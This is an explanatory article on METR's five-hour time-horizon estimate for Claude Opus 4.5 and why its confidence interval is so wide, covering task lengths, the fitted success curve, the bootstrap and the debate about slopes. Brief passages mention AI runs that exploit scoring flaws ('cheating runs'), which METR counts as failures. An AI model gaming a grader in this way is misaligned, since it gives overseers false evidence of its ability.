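# METR's Five-Hour Time-Horizon Estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 and Its Wide Confidence Interval

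## What a time horizon is, and what the trend predicted before December 2025

In December 2025 METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled human about 4 hours 49 minutes. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes (METR, 2026). People have argued over the estimate since, because the central figure suggested that AI progress had sped up, but the interval was wide enough to be consistent with no change of pace.

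METR's estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 is a 50% time horizon, which means that the model's fitted success rate is 50% on tasks that take humans that long. METR introduced the measure in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), as a replacement for ordinary benchmark scores. Models soon reach the top of any one benchmark, and 60% on one test has no clear relation to 60% on another. Measuring tasks by human working time puts GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on the same scale as the models of 2025.

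### The tasks and their lengths

METR's first task set, TH1, has 170 tasks from three sources. The largest source is HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), with 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. These tasks take a human from one minute to 30 hours. A one-minute task is to find a simple fact on Wikipedia, and a nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data files from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to write custom graphics processor code that makes a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

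RE-Bench adds seven machine learning research problems, each rated at eight hours. In one, the solver receives a language model with scrambled word representations and must recover as much of its performance as possible.

The other 66 tasks, SWAA (Software Atomic Actions), are single steps that take 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking which of four files most likely contains a password. METR wrote them because HCAST's tasks start at about a minute, and GPT-3 solved nothing in HCAST or RE-Bench. Without these shorter tasks, METR could not have placed the early models on the scale.

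Every task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result. To find out how long tasks take, METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average, timed them, and paid bonuses for success and speed. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 of these timed attempts, called human baselines, which totaled 2,529 hours of work. METR's own staff did the SWAA tasks in a purpose-built web app because the usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to each timing.

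A task's length is the geometric mean of its successful baseline times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long, while the ordinary average would be two and a half. Human times for the same task tend to differ by multiples (one person may take three times as long as another), and Kwa and colleagues found that the geometric mean predicted AI success better than the ordinary average. METR estimates that using the ordinary average would make tasks about 25% longer.

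METR excludes failed baselines when it calculates task lengths, and only 286 of the 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded. Kwa and colleagues defend the exclusion by arguing that people often failed for reasons that do not apply to an AI: they got bored, lacked the right expertise, or gave up early because the pay scheme rewarded moving on to the next task. They also concede that the exclusion makes measured lengths too short, especially for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. METR had no usable baseline for 21 HCAST tasks, so its researchers estimated the lengths. On RE-Bench, by contrast, all baseliners had eight hours, so task length is fixed in advance, and an AI passes if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

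### From passes and failures to a horizon

METR gives each AI a scaffold, a program that lets it run commands and read the results, and has it attempt every task about eight times. METR marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, setting the threshold at the human level for tasks with graded scores. If an AI passes by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, METR changes the mark to a fail.

Next comes the success curve, which gives the AI's chance of success for each task length. METR writes it as

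p = σ(β(log h − log t)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the task length and p is the chance of success. METR fits h and β separately for each AI, choosing the values that make the observed passes and failures most likely. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, sets how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR weights each task in a family of n similar tasks by 1/√n, so a family of 16 near-identical puzzles counts as four tasks.

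Solving the same equation for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At p = 0.5 the bracket equals 1, so the formula reduces to h. At p = 0.8 the bracket equals 1/4, and the formula gives the 80% time horizon.

An invented AI with h = 60 minutes and β = 1 has a σ(log 4), or 80%, chance of succeeding on a 15-minute task and a 20% chance on a four-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is therefore 15 minutes. If the slope β is halved to 0.5 while h stays at 60 minutes, the chance on a 15-minute task drops to 67%, the chance on a four-hour task rises to 33%, and the 80% time horizon shrinks to under four minutes. The headline 50% time horizon is still 60 minutes, even though the AI is much less dependable on short tasks. A shallow slope also makes the 50% time horizon harder to estimate. With β = 0.5, the success rate falls only from 59% on 30-minute tasks to 41% on two-hour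 tasks, so a few lucky or unlucky results can move the estimated 50% crossing a long way in either direction.

For the models that Kwa and colleagues tested, the 80% time horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, which corresponds to a slope between about 0.8 and 1. METR gets its confidence intervals from a bootstrap, redrawing the data at random many times and refitting the curve each time.

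The same AI can have a different time horizon if the distribution of tasks changes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) makes this explicit by restating the success curve as the AI's average success on tasks of a given length drawn from some distribution of tasks. The horizon is then the length at which that average falls to the chosen rate.

### What the number does not mean

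The hours in a five-hour horizon measure how long a task takes a person, not how long an AI can work unattended. When AIs can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people, and METR does not use their working time in the calculation. METR also does not count a batch of small jobs as one long task, so it would treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times.

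The 50% success rate at the horizon mostly reflects how many tasks of that length an AI can do, rather than even odds on every task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its estimates, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

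METR's time horizons compare AI with baseliners who had the right skills but no history with the project. Kwa and colleagues checked how much this matters using a handful of real issues from one of METR's own code repositories. The maintainers resolved them 5 to 18 times faster than contractors did; one fix took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. AI succeeded on these issues about as often as the contractors' times would predict, and less often than the maintainers' times would. So a five-hour horizon does not mean that an AI can do what an experienced employee does in five hours on familiar code.

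The five-hour horizon also does not apply to every kind of task. METR applied the method to other fields and found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. It puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee at about two minutes. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks (*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, 2025).

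Most jobs are messier than the test tasks. Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 features of messy work, such as changing surroundings or irreversible mistakes. Each additional feature lowered AI success rates by about eight percentage points relative to what the task's length alone would predict. The average task had 3.2 of these features, while writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15. Success rates on messier tasks rose at a similar pace over time, which is some reason to trust the growth trend more than the absolute level. Even in the tests, AI fails half its attempts at tasks as long as its 50% time horizon, so that measure is a poor guide to what one can delegate when the work needs 98% reliability or is hard to check.

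The same method gives the human baseliners a time horizon of about an hour and a half, although they had up to eight hours per task and one might expect a horizon of about that length. Kwa and colleagues regard this figure as artificially low, for the reasons that led them to discard failed baselines. Still, it shows why a two-hour horizon should not be read as "better than humans at anything under two hours".

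### The trend up to November 2025

METR was mainly interested in how horizons grow, so it plotted frontier models, those among the most capable at their time, by release date and horizon, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, so the method does not build in exponential growth. The estimates still grew exponentially, from about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about an hour for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025.

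The time horizon doubled about every seven months. Kwa and colleagues estimate the doubling time at 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. In January 2026 METR put it at 196 days (162 to 223), using the same task set and adding the later models of 2025. These intervals are narrower than those for individual horizons because errors in the horizon estimates tend to go in the same direction. If the set contains unusually easy tasks, every AI's horizon comes out too high, but the slope of the trend line hardly changes. According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a tenfold error in all the horizons would shift the forecast dates by only about two years.

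Whether growth had sped up since 2024 was much less certain. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, was clearly above the long-run trend line (p = 0.006), and by August METR (2025) had written that recent progress may have outpaced the long-term trend. But the estimate of the faster rate was based on few models (seven in the original analysis) and depended on which data were included. Kwa and colleagues report a doubling time of 143 days for the 2024 models on the full task set and about three months without SWAA. They suspected that developers had begun training models specifically to carry out long sequences of actions. Such training could keep growth fast for years, or it could give a single boost that ends once the easy gains are gone.

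The central forecast for when an AI would reach a time horizon of one working month (167 hours) was mid-2029 at the long-run growth rate, but 2027 or even late 2026 at the faster rate of 2024 and 2025.

The readings of 2025 before Opus 4.5 were these:

| AI | Developer | Released in 2025 | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February | 56 min | 28 min to 1 h 34 min |
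| o3 | OpenAI | April | 1 h 34 min | 48 min to 2 h 45 min |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July | 1 h 49 min | 48 min to 3 h 55 min |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August | 2 h 17 min | 1 h 8 min to 4 h 41 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI | November | 2 h 42 min | 1 h 15 min to 5 h 50 min |

The intervals come from METR's January 2026 list, except for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, where the table uses the figures METR announced in November 2025. In the January list, that model's horizon is 2 hours 53 minutes, and GPT-5's changes by one minute. Each interval runs from about half the estimate to about twice the estimate, and all five overlap. From the first row to the last, the horizon doubled about every 175 days, a little faster than the long-run rate.

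METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also shows how much the estimate depended on decisions about the data. When METR left out seven tasks it judged faulty, the horizon rose from the announced 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. When it counted the cheating runs as successes, the horizon was 3 hours 50 minutes. METR considered the announced figure on trend because it lay between the predictions of the seven-month doubling time and a more recent doubling time of about 122 days, or four months.

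Those two rates give a rough forecast for Opus 4.5. Anthropic released it in late November 2025, 109 days after OpenAI released GPT-5. Starting from GPT-5's 137 minutes:

- the slow trend, doubling every 196 days, predicts 137 × 2^(109/196), or about 200 minutes (3 hours 20 minutes);
- the fast trend, doubling every 122 days, predicts 137 × 2^(109/122), or about 255 minutes (4 hours 15 minutes).

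METR calculated the 196-day rate from models through November 2025, including Opus 4.5, so it is slightly flawed as a forecast. The older figure of 207 days does not have that problem and gives 197 minutes, so the choice of rate makes little difference.

The forecast depends more on the starting model than on the growth rate. Extrapolating from GPT-5 would have put GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at roughly 200 minutes on the slow trend and nearly 250 on the fast one, well above the 162 that METR measured. METR could still call that result on trend because it used lines fitted through many models, not a line drawn from GPT-5. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came out only days before Opus 4.5, so anyone extrapolating from it would have expected less than 170 minutes from a late-November frontier model at either rate.

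The slow and fast predictions that start from GPT-5 differ by about 55 minutes, or roughly a quarter. A single time-horizon estimate in 2025 was uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

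## What METR published in December 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, according to *Claude Opus 4.5*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's catalog of models. In *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, Anthropic called it the best model in the world for coding. The company also reported that the model had outscored every human candidate so far on its two-hour take-home exam for performance engineering applicants.

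METR published its estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) for Claude Opus 4.5 on 19 December, 25 days after the model's release. METR said this was the highest time horizon it had published and that it was still evaluating other recent models.

Opus 4.5's estimate was 2 hours 7 minutes (78%) longer than the previous record, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 2 hours 42 minutes from a month earlier. It also exceeded both rough forecasts that start from GPT-5 (200 and 255 minutes). But the two models' confidence intervals overlap so much that each contains the other's central estimate. Models share much of the error, so a comparison between two of them is somewhat more reliable than their separate intervals suggest. Even so, one of the original METR paper's main authors wrote on METR's website in January 2026 that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

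### METR's doubts about the upper bound

The interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Its lower end was the estimate divided by 2.7 and its upper end was the estimate multiplied by 4.2, whereas METR's earlier intervals in 2025 had extended about a factor of two in each direction. METR said in the announcement that its task suite had too few long tasks to set a confident upper limit, and that it did not think the high upper bound reflected what Opus 4.5 could actually do.

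METR also said it would be surprised if more investigation showed a 50% time horizon above 20 hours. It based this on its staff's experience of using the model, the model's performance on particular tasks, including some outside the suite, and its scores on other benchmarks. The interval calculation uses none of this evidence, so the 20-hour figure reflects METR's own judgment.

Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 152. At its release, that placed it second among the models Epoch tracked, behind a Google DeepMind model released six days earlier, which scored 153. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scores 148. These scores fit a model at the frontier, but not one far ahead of every competitor, as a 20-hour horizon would have implied.

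METR also had a practical reason to comment on the upper bound. In its November risk assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it had extrapolated the time horizons of OpenAI's models to a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It believed that most ways of extrapolating would give less than 20 hours, and argued that even a model at that level would be unlikely to speed up AI research tenfold or to keep itself running without human control. If the upper bound for Opus 4.5 had been realistic, a public model from another company would already have passed 20 hours, four months before April 2026.

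METR promised an updated task suite and released it at the end of January. Until then, it gave no narrower numerical range, and its doubts about the upper bound did not make the central estimate more precise. In January, a METR author wrote that they had "no idea" whether the true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

### An 80% time horizon of 27 minutes

Although Opus 4.5 set a record for the 50% time horizon, METR estimated its 80% horizon at only 27 minutes. That was shorter than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 32 minutes and barely longer than the 26 minutes GPT-5 had scored in August. The record 50% horizon had more than doubled since August.

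The five-minute deficit means little by itself, because METR's November estimate of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 80% horizon, around 30 minutes, had a confidence interval of 9 to 80 minutes.

The ratio between the two horizons is more unusual. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was nearly 11 times as long as its 80% horizon, compared with about five times for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Kwa and colleagues had found ratios of four to six, and in November METR still expected a ratio of around four for future models.

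METR attributed the gap to a flatter success curve, since Opus 4.5 did relatively well on the longer tasks. Success on long tasks can hold down the 80% horizon because of how the curve is fitted. Suppose an AI starts to solve a few more eight-hour tasks and does no worse on anything else. The fitted curve must rise at the long end, but it has only two parameters, so the best fit may be a shallower curve that is lower at the short end. That curve crosses 80% at a shorter task length, although the AI has not become worse at any task. METR lists this among the limitations of its method, and for the same reason warns against treating the 80% horizon as a fully independent estimate. In March 2026, METR showed that failures on very short tasks also flatten the curve.

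### Where the two success curves cross

METR's announcement did not give the slopes of the two curves, but they follow from the published horizons. Rearranging the formula for the 80% time horizon gives

β = ln 4 / ln(50% horizon / 80% horizon)

- For Opus 4.5, β = 1.386 / ln(289/27) = 0.58.
- For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, β = 1.386 / ln(162/32) = 0.85.

These slopes are calculated from METR's rounded figures, not numbers METR announced, and the rounding could shift either by about 0.01. They agree well with the slopes in *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* (2026), an essay that compares METR's success curves for AIs with its curve for humans. The essay gives slopes per doubling of task length, without the minus signs, of 0.40 for Opus 4.5 and 0.58 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Dividing by ln 2 converts these to 0.58 and 0.84 in METR's units.

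With a slope and a 50% horizon for each model, one can redraw both curves. They cross at the task length t where the two models have the same fitted chance of success:

ln t = (0.85 × ln 162 − 0.58 × ln 289) / (0.85 − 0.58)

With unrounded slopes, this gives a task length of 46 minutes, at which both models have a 74% chance of success. The table shows the chances at other lengths, calculated the same way.

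| Task length | Opus 4.5, calculated success rate | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, calculated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% | 99% |
| 15 minutes | 85% | 88% |
| 30 minutes | 79% | 81% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 70% |
| 2 hours | 63% | 56% |
| 4 hours | 53% | 42% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 28% |
| 16 hours | 33% | 18% |

Opus 4.5 therefore looked better only on tasks longer than about 45 minutes. Its curve was at most four percentage points lower on shorter tasks and as much as 15 points higher on the longest ones. The December estimate was a record mostly because of Opus 4.5's performance on tasks lasting several hours, of which the suite had the fewest.

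The exact crossing point is uncertain because it depends on which estimates are used. If GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 80% horizon was 30 minutes, as METR had said in November, the curves cross at 39 minutes. In its January 2026 list, METR gave that model a 50% horizon of 173 minutes instead of 162, and using that figure with the 32-minute 80% horizon moves the crossing to 49 minutes. With any of these figures, the two models perform similarly on short tasks and there is a large gap between them on long ones.

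### The results by task length

The fitted curve summarizes results that were much less regular. METR's bar charts show how often each model succeeded on tasks of different lengths. Commenters who read the charts for Opus 4.5 reported that it solved about a quarter of the tasks of two to four hours, about half of those of four to 16 hours, and none of those of 16 to 32 hours. The middle column below is calculated from the recovered slope.

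| Task length | Success rate on the fitted curve | Observed success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | falls from 63% to 53% | about 25% |
| 4 to 16 hours | falls from 53% to 33% | about 50% |
| 16 to 32 hours | falls from 33% to 25% | 0% |

Opus 4.5 did far worse than its curve predicts on tasks of two to four hours, somewhat better on tasks of four to 16 hours, and far worse on the longest tasks. The curve gives a 29% success rate at the middle of the longest range, but Opus 4.5 had no successes in that range.

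This is a problem for the method because METR's success curve can only fall as tasks get longer, so it cannot reproduce a dip at three hours followed by a recovery at eight. The fitted curve is a compromise, and it crosses 50% at 289 minutes. That length is near the boundary between a range where Opus 4.5 succeeded a quarter of the time and a range where it succeeded about half the time. The results around five hours do not themselves show success falling through 50%.

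A different rule for calculating the horizon could give a very different result. Shashwat Goel, a critic of METR's chart, published *How to game the METR plot* (2025) the day the Opus 4.5 estimate came out. In the discussion below the essay, Goel asked what would happen if METR defined the horizon as the start of the first range of task lengths in which a model's success rate falls below 50%. Under that rule, Opus 4.5's horizon would be two hours at most. Using the end of the last range in which it solved about half the tasks would give 16 hours. METR's fitted curve uses all the results instead of those in one narrow range, but it has to assume a particular shape.

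The dip may have more to do with the tasks' subject matter than with their length. Goel counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours in the data behind METR's original paper. (The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that the whole test covers 14 samples, but the suite had 170 tasks.) Only six of the 14 took between two and four hours, and most of those were "capture the flag" cybersecurity contests, in which the solver breaks into a prepared system to retrieve hidden text. So a model that is weak at cybersecurity will look weak at three-hour tasks in general.

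There is some evidence that this happened to Anthropic's models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, solved about 60% of the tasks of one to two hours and none of those of two to four hours. Its estimated horizon was just under an hour because its failures on the longer tasks pulled the curve down. Commenters who compared METR's charts noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on tasks of eight to 16 hours than on tasks of two to four hours, while OpenAI's models, apart from o4-mini, mostly did worse as tasks got longer.

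Goel suspects that Anthropic avoided training its models on cybersecurity because the skill is dangerous if misused. That would explain the pattern, but it is a guess, as Goel acknowledges.

Chance is another possible explanation. If the six tasks were independent and Opus 4.5 had a 58% chance of being able to do each one, as its curve implies for the middle of the range, it would manage two or fewer about 21% of the time and one or none about 5% of the time. Its success rate of a quarter is equivalent to one and a half of the six tasks, which is unlucky but not extraordinary.

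A score of zero on the longest tasks is also weak evidence. The suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and seven of those were RE-Bench problems rated at exactly eight hours, so at most seven were longer than 16 hours. An AI with a 29% chance of solving each of seven tasks would fail all of them 9% of the time, and more often if there were fewer tasks.

Tasks of the same length can also differ widely in difficulty for an AI. In METR's later runs on five of the RE-Bench problems, Opus 4.5's success rates were 0%, 25%, 25%, 50% and 100%. The average success rate for a range of task lengths therefore depends heavily on which tasks are in it.

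### Baseline performance or slope

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons also started a debate about what kind of progress Opus 4.5 represented. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, had recently suggested that AI can improve in two ways. Its baseline performance can rise, so it does better at every task length. Or it can get better at turning extra time into results, so its performance falls less as tasks get longer. Higher baseline performance lifts METR's whole curve, and better use of time makes the slope shallower.

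The distinction matters for forecasts. If progress comes mainly from baseline performance, time horizons could keep growing exponentially for as long as the improvements continue. If it comes from the slope, growth measured against humans could become much faster than exponential. Humans also succeed less often as tasks get longer, and Kokotajlo was interested in the crossover point, the task length up to which an AI does better than people. As the AI's slope approaches the human slope, that point moves toward infinity.

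One commenter thought that a flat 80% horizon combined with a rising 50% horizon might indicate improving baseline performance. The reply from *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* was that the opposite was true, and the arithmetic supports it. If the slope of the curve stays the same, improving baseline performance multiplies every horizon by the same factor. An improvement that raised the 50% horizon from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 162 minutes to Claude Opus 4.5's 289 would therefore also have raised the 80% horizon from 32 minutes to 57, but METR measured 27 minutes for Opus 4.5.

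A change of slope alone does not fit the estimates either. If Opus 4.5 had matched GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on one-minute tasks and its success rate had fallen more slowly as tasks got longer, it would have needed a slope of 0.77 to reach a 50% horizon of 289 minutes. That slope gives an 80% horizon of 47 minutes. The estimate was 27 minutes, so the curve must also start lower. The fitted success rate on one-minute tasks is 96% for Opus 4.5 and 99% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. This matches the finding in *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* that Opus 4.5's baseline was slightly worse than that of earlier models and that its gain came from the slope.

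The essay then compares Opus 4.5 with METR's human baseliners. Their slopes per doubling of task length are almost the same, at 0.40 for Opus 4.5 and 0.38 for the baseliners. The baseliners' curve crosses GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's at 440 minutes, a little over seven hours, and Opus 4.5's at 444 billion minutes, more than 800,000 years.

The author warns readers not to take that figure seriously, because when two slopes are nearly equal, a tiny error in either greatly changes the crossover point. The crossover point also depends on how good the human baseliners were. METR's curve puts their chance of completing a 16-hour task at 22%, and METR thinks they lacked the incentive to persist with long tasks. If better-motivated people would succeed 50% of the time, the crossover point falls to 35.9 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 39.4 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which puts Opus 4.5 slightly behind the older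 model on the same test results.

There was also no firm trend toward shallower slopes before December. A commenter on the essay compared models by the ratio of their 50% horizon to their 80% horizon, which is larger when the slope is shallower. OpenAI's models showed no clear direction, with ratios of 5.5 for GPT-4o, 4.4 for o3, 5.2 for GPT-5 and 5.4 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The essay's author replied that a regression on METR's own slope values does show OpenAI's slopes getting shallower (p ≈ 0.04), but conceded that the trend across all companies was statistically significant only when Opus 4.5 was included. The claim that AI slopes in general were catching up with the human slope therefore relied on the estimate it was meant to explain.

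A shallow slope can also have causes other than skill at long tasks. Before Opus 4.5, the highest ratios belonged to a version of DeepSeek's R1, at 8.5, and xAI's Grok 4, at 7.1. Grok 4 had failed some tasks that take people two seconds or two minutes, and such failures flatten the curve at the short end. Opus 4.5's slope also reflects its poor results on tasks of two to four hours and better results on those of four to 16, which may come from the mix of subjects. The reply to the commenter correctly described how the fitted curve had changed, but a handful of tasks with such uneven results is not enough evidence that Opus 4.5 had become nearly as good as people at keeping up its performance on longer work.

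## Why the interval ran from under two hours to over twenty

METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 on one suite of tasks, so it estimated how much the horizon would vary with different tasks by recalculating it many times on random redraws of the results. The 95% confidence interval spans the middle 95% of those recalculated horizons.

### The bootstrap, step by step

This technique, the bootstrap, treats the tasks in the suite as a sample from a larger pool of similar tasks that METR could have used. The tasks come in families. Kwa and colleagues divide HCAST into 46 families and SWAA into five. One HCAST family, for instance, consists of making crossword puzzles of different sizes. In each round of the bootstrap, as METR describes it, a program does the following:

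1. It draws families at random until it has as many as the suite contains. It can draw the same family several times and miss others entirely.
2. Within each family it has drawn, it draws tasks in the same way.
3. For each of those tasks, it draws from the AI's recorded attempts in the same way.
4. It recalculates the weights that keep large families from dominating, fits a new success curve, and records the 50% time horizon.

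Kwa and colleagues ran 10,000 rounds. Sorting the 10,000 horizons and dropping the lowest 250 and the highest 250 leaves the 95% interval.

With dozens of families in the suite, any given family is missing from about 37% of rounds and appears at least twice in about 26%. The program draws families first because an AI that can make one crossword can probably make the others. If it drew tasks individually, it would treat near-copies as independent evidence, and the interval would be too narrow.

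### A worked example

The arithmetic is easy for an invented suite with only two task lengths, because the fitted curve then passes exactly through the AI's average success rate at each length. Suppose an AI makes four attempts at each of these tasks:

| Family | Task length | Tasks | Passes out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | 5 minutes | 4 | 4, 4, 4 and 2 |
| File search | 5 minutes | 1 | 4 |
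| Bug fix | 5 minutes | 1 | 4 |
| Data cleaning | 5 minutes | 1 | 3 |
| Graphics code | 8 hours | 1 | 4 |
| Model training | 8 hours | 1 | 0 |
| Code breaking | 8 hours | 1 | 1 |

Each of the four puzzles has a weight of 1/√4, or one half. With those weights, the AI's success rate on the five-minute tasks is 90%. It passes five of 12 attempts at the eight-hour tasks, or 42%. The curve through those two points has a slope of 0.56 and a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 22 minutes, both close to the figures for Opus 4.5.

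In one round of the bootstrap, the program draws each five-minute family once, model training once, code breaking twice, and graphics code not at all. It then redraws the attempts, which gives one copy of the code-breaking task one pass and the other copy two. The eight-hour tasks now have three passes in 12 attempts. If the success rate on the five-minute tasks is 90% again, the horizon falls to 1 hour 45 minutes.

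If the program draws graphics code instead of model training in another, otherwise identical round, success on the eight-hour tasks is seven out of 12, and the horizon rises to more than 18 hours.

| | Success at 5 minutes | Success at 8 hours | Slope | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original results | 90% | 42% | 0.56 | 4 h 22 min |
| Round without graphics code | 90% | 25% | 0.72 | 1 h 45 min |
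| Round without model training | 90% | 58% | 0.41 | 18 h 16 min |

The two rounds differ by a single task. Compared with the original results, the success rate at eight hours falls by 17 percentage points in one round and rises by 17 in the other. But the horizon shrinks by a factor of 2.5 in the first and grows by a factor of 4.2 in the second. Better results on the long tasks both raise the curve and flatten it, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Worse results make the curve steeper, so the horizon moves less.

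METR's real suite has many more tasks, so swapping one has a smaller effect, but the interval for Opus 4.5 is still lopsided in the same way.

### What the interval measures

The interval shows how much the estimate might vary if METR drew a new set of similar tasks and tested the same model on them. For the lower end, one of METR's authors explained that 2.5% of the time, the random draw would pick tasks hard enough for the program to put Opus 4.5 below 1 hour 49 minutes.

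Running the model again on the same tasks changes the result much less. When METR moved to new testing software in January 2026, it reran five models on the TH1 tasks. Opus 4.5's horizon fell from 289 minutes to 270. The largest changes were a 35% fall for GPT-4o and a 34% rise for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the new software may partly explain. The rerun's interval for Opus 4.5 was 106 to 1,258 minutes, almost as wide as before, because the tasks were the same.

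The bootstrap uses only the test results, so the interval also does not mean that Opus 4.5's true horizon has a 95% chance of lying inside it. METR could publish an upper end that it did not believe because it knew other things about the model.

The ends of the interval are also imprecise. METR's December announcement gave an interval equivalent to 109 to 1,225 minutes. Its January post, for the same 289-minute estimate, gives 110 to 1,268 minutes in one table and 104 to 1,285 in another. METR does not explain the differences, but only 250 of 10,000 rounds lie beyond each end, so chance alone can shift an end by a few percent. "About 21 hours" would describe the upper end as well as "20 hours 25 minutes" does.

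Most bootstrap rounds gave horizons well inside the interval. If the results on each side of the estimate follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about two thirds of all results fall between three and ten hours, which is still a wide range.

The calculation leaves out some kinds of error. Every round uses METR's task lengths as if they were exact, although many are estimates. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that allowing for uncertain lengths widens the intervals by 14%. Every round also fits the same type of curve, in which difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length. Nguyen and Fithian found that for AIs, difficulty hardly rises as tasks lengthen from two to 30 minutes.

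The assumed curve narrows the interval. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* described estimating each model's success rate at every task length using only tasks of similar length, then keeping all the lengths at which the rate could plausibly be 50%. The resulting intervals were somewhat wider than METR's. With METR's curve, results on ten-minute tasks also affect the estimate of a five-hour horizon, which is useful only if the curve has the right shape.

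### Few tasks near the horizon

An AI's estimated horizon depends most on tasks it has a middling chance of completing. In METR's model, with the slope held fixed, the information one task provides about the horizon is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the AI's chance of success. This is 0.25 for a task at the horizon, which for Opus 4.5 is about five hours long. For a ten-second task, where Opus 4.5's fitted chance of success is about 99%, it is just over 0.01. About 20 ten-second tasks therefore provide as much information as one five-hour task, and all 66 SWAA tasks together provide about as much as three five-hour tasks.

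TH1 had 170 tasks, but most of them were far too short to be informative about a horizon of several hours:

| Task length | Number of tasks in TH1 |
|---|---|
| Up to 30 seconds | 66 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 14 |
| 8 hours or more | 14 |
| All other lengths (1 minute to 1 hour, and 4 to 8 hours) | 76 |

The figure for one to four hours is Goel's count, and the last row is the total minus the other rows. Only six of the 14 longest tasks had human baselines, so METR relied on estimated lengths for the other eight.

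With 14 tasks, the result depends heavily on which tasks happen to be drawn. Suppose an AI can always do 40% of the tasks that take eight hours or more and can never do the rest. In a random draw of 14 such tasks, the share it can do will typically differ from 40% by about 13 percentage points. Running each task eight times, or 80 times, does not reduce that error, because the AI gets the same result every time.

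Repeated attempts would help if the AI instead had an independent 40% chance on each attempt. Eight attempts at each of 14 tasks would then bring the typical error down to about five percentage points. Real models fall between these two cases. According to METR, GPT-5 got the same result on every attempt for about two thirds of the tasks near its horizon, so adding tasks reduces the uncertainty much more than adding attempts.

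### A shallow slope magnifies the error

The effect of the slope is easiest to see in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 50% chance has log-odds of zero, and a 62% chance has log-odds of about 0.5. METR's success curve is a straight line in these units:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β(ln h − ln t)

Suppose a different draw of tasks happens to be easier for the AI, and its log-odds rise by d at every task length. The line moves up by d, and since it falls by β for each unit of ln t, it now crosses zero d/β further to the right. The new horizon is

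h × e^(d/β)

The 13-point error in the last example would produce a shift of about 0.5. A shift of 0.5 multiplies or divides the horizon by 1.8 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which has a slope of 0.85, and by 2.4 for Opus 4.5, which has a slope of 0.58. The same luck with the tasks therefore has a larger effect on Opus 4.5's estimate.

The formula also roughly shows how much of the extra width comes from the slope. METR's November interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max extended a factor of 2.2 in each direction. At that model's slope of 0.85, this corresponds to a shift of about 0.66 in log-odds. The same shift at Opus 4.5's slope gives a factor of 3.1 in each direction, or an interval from about 1 hour 35 minutes to a little under 15 hours.

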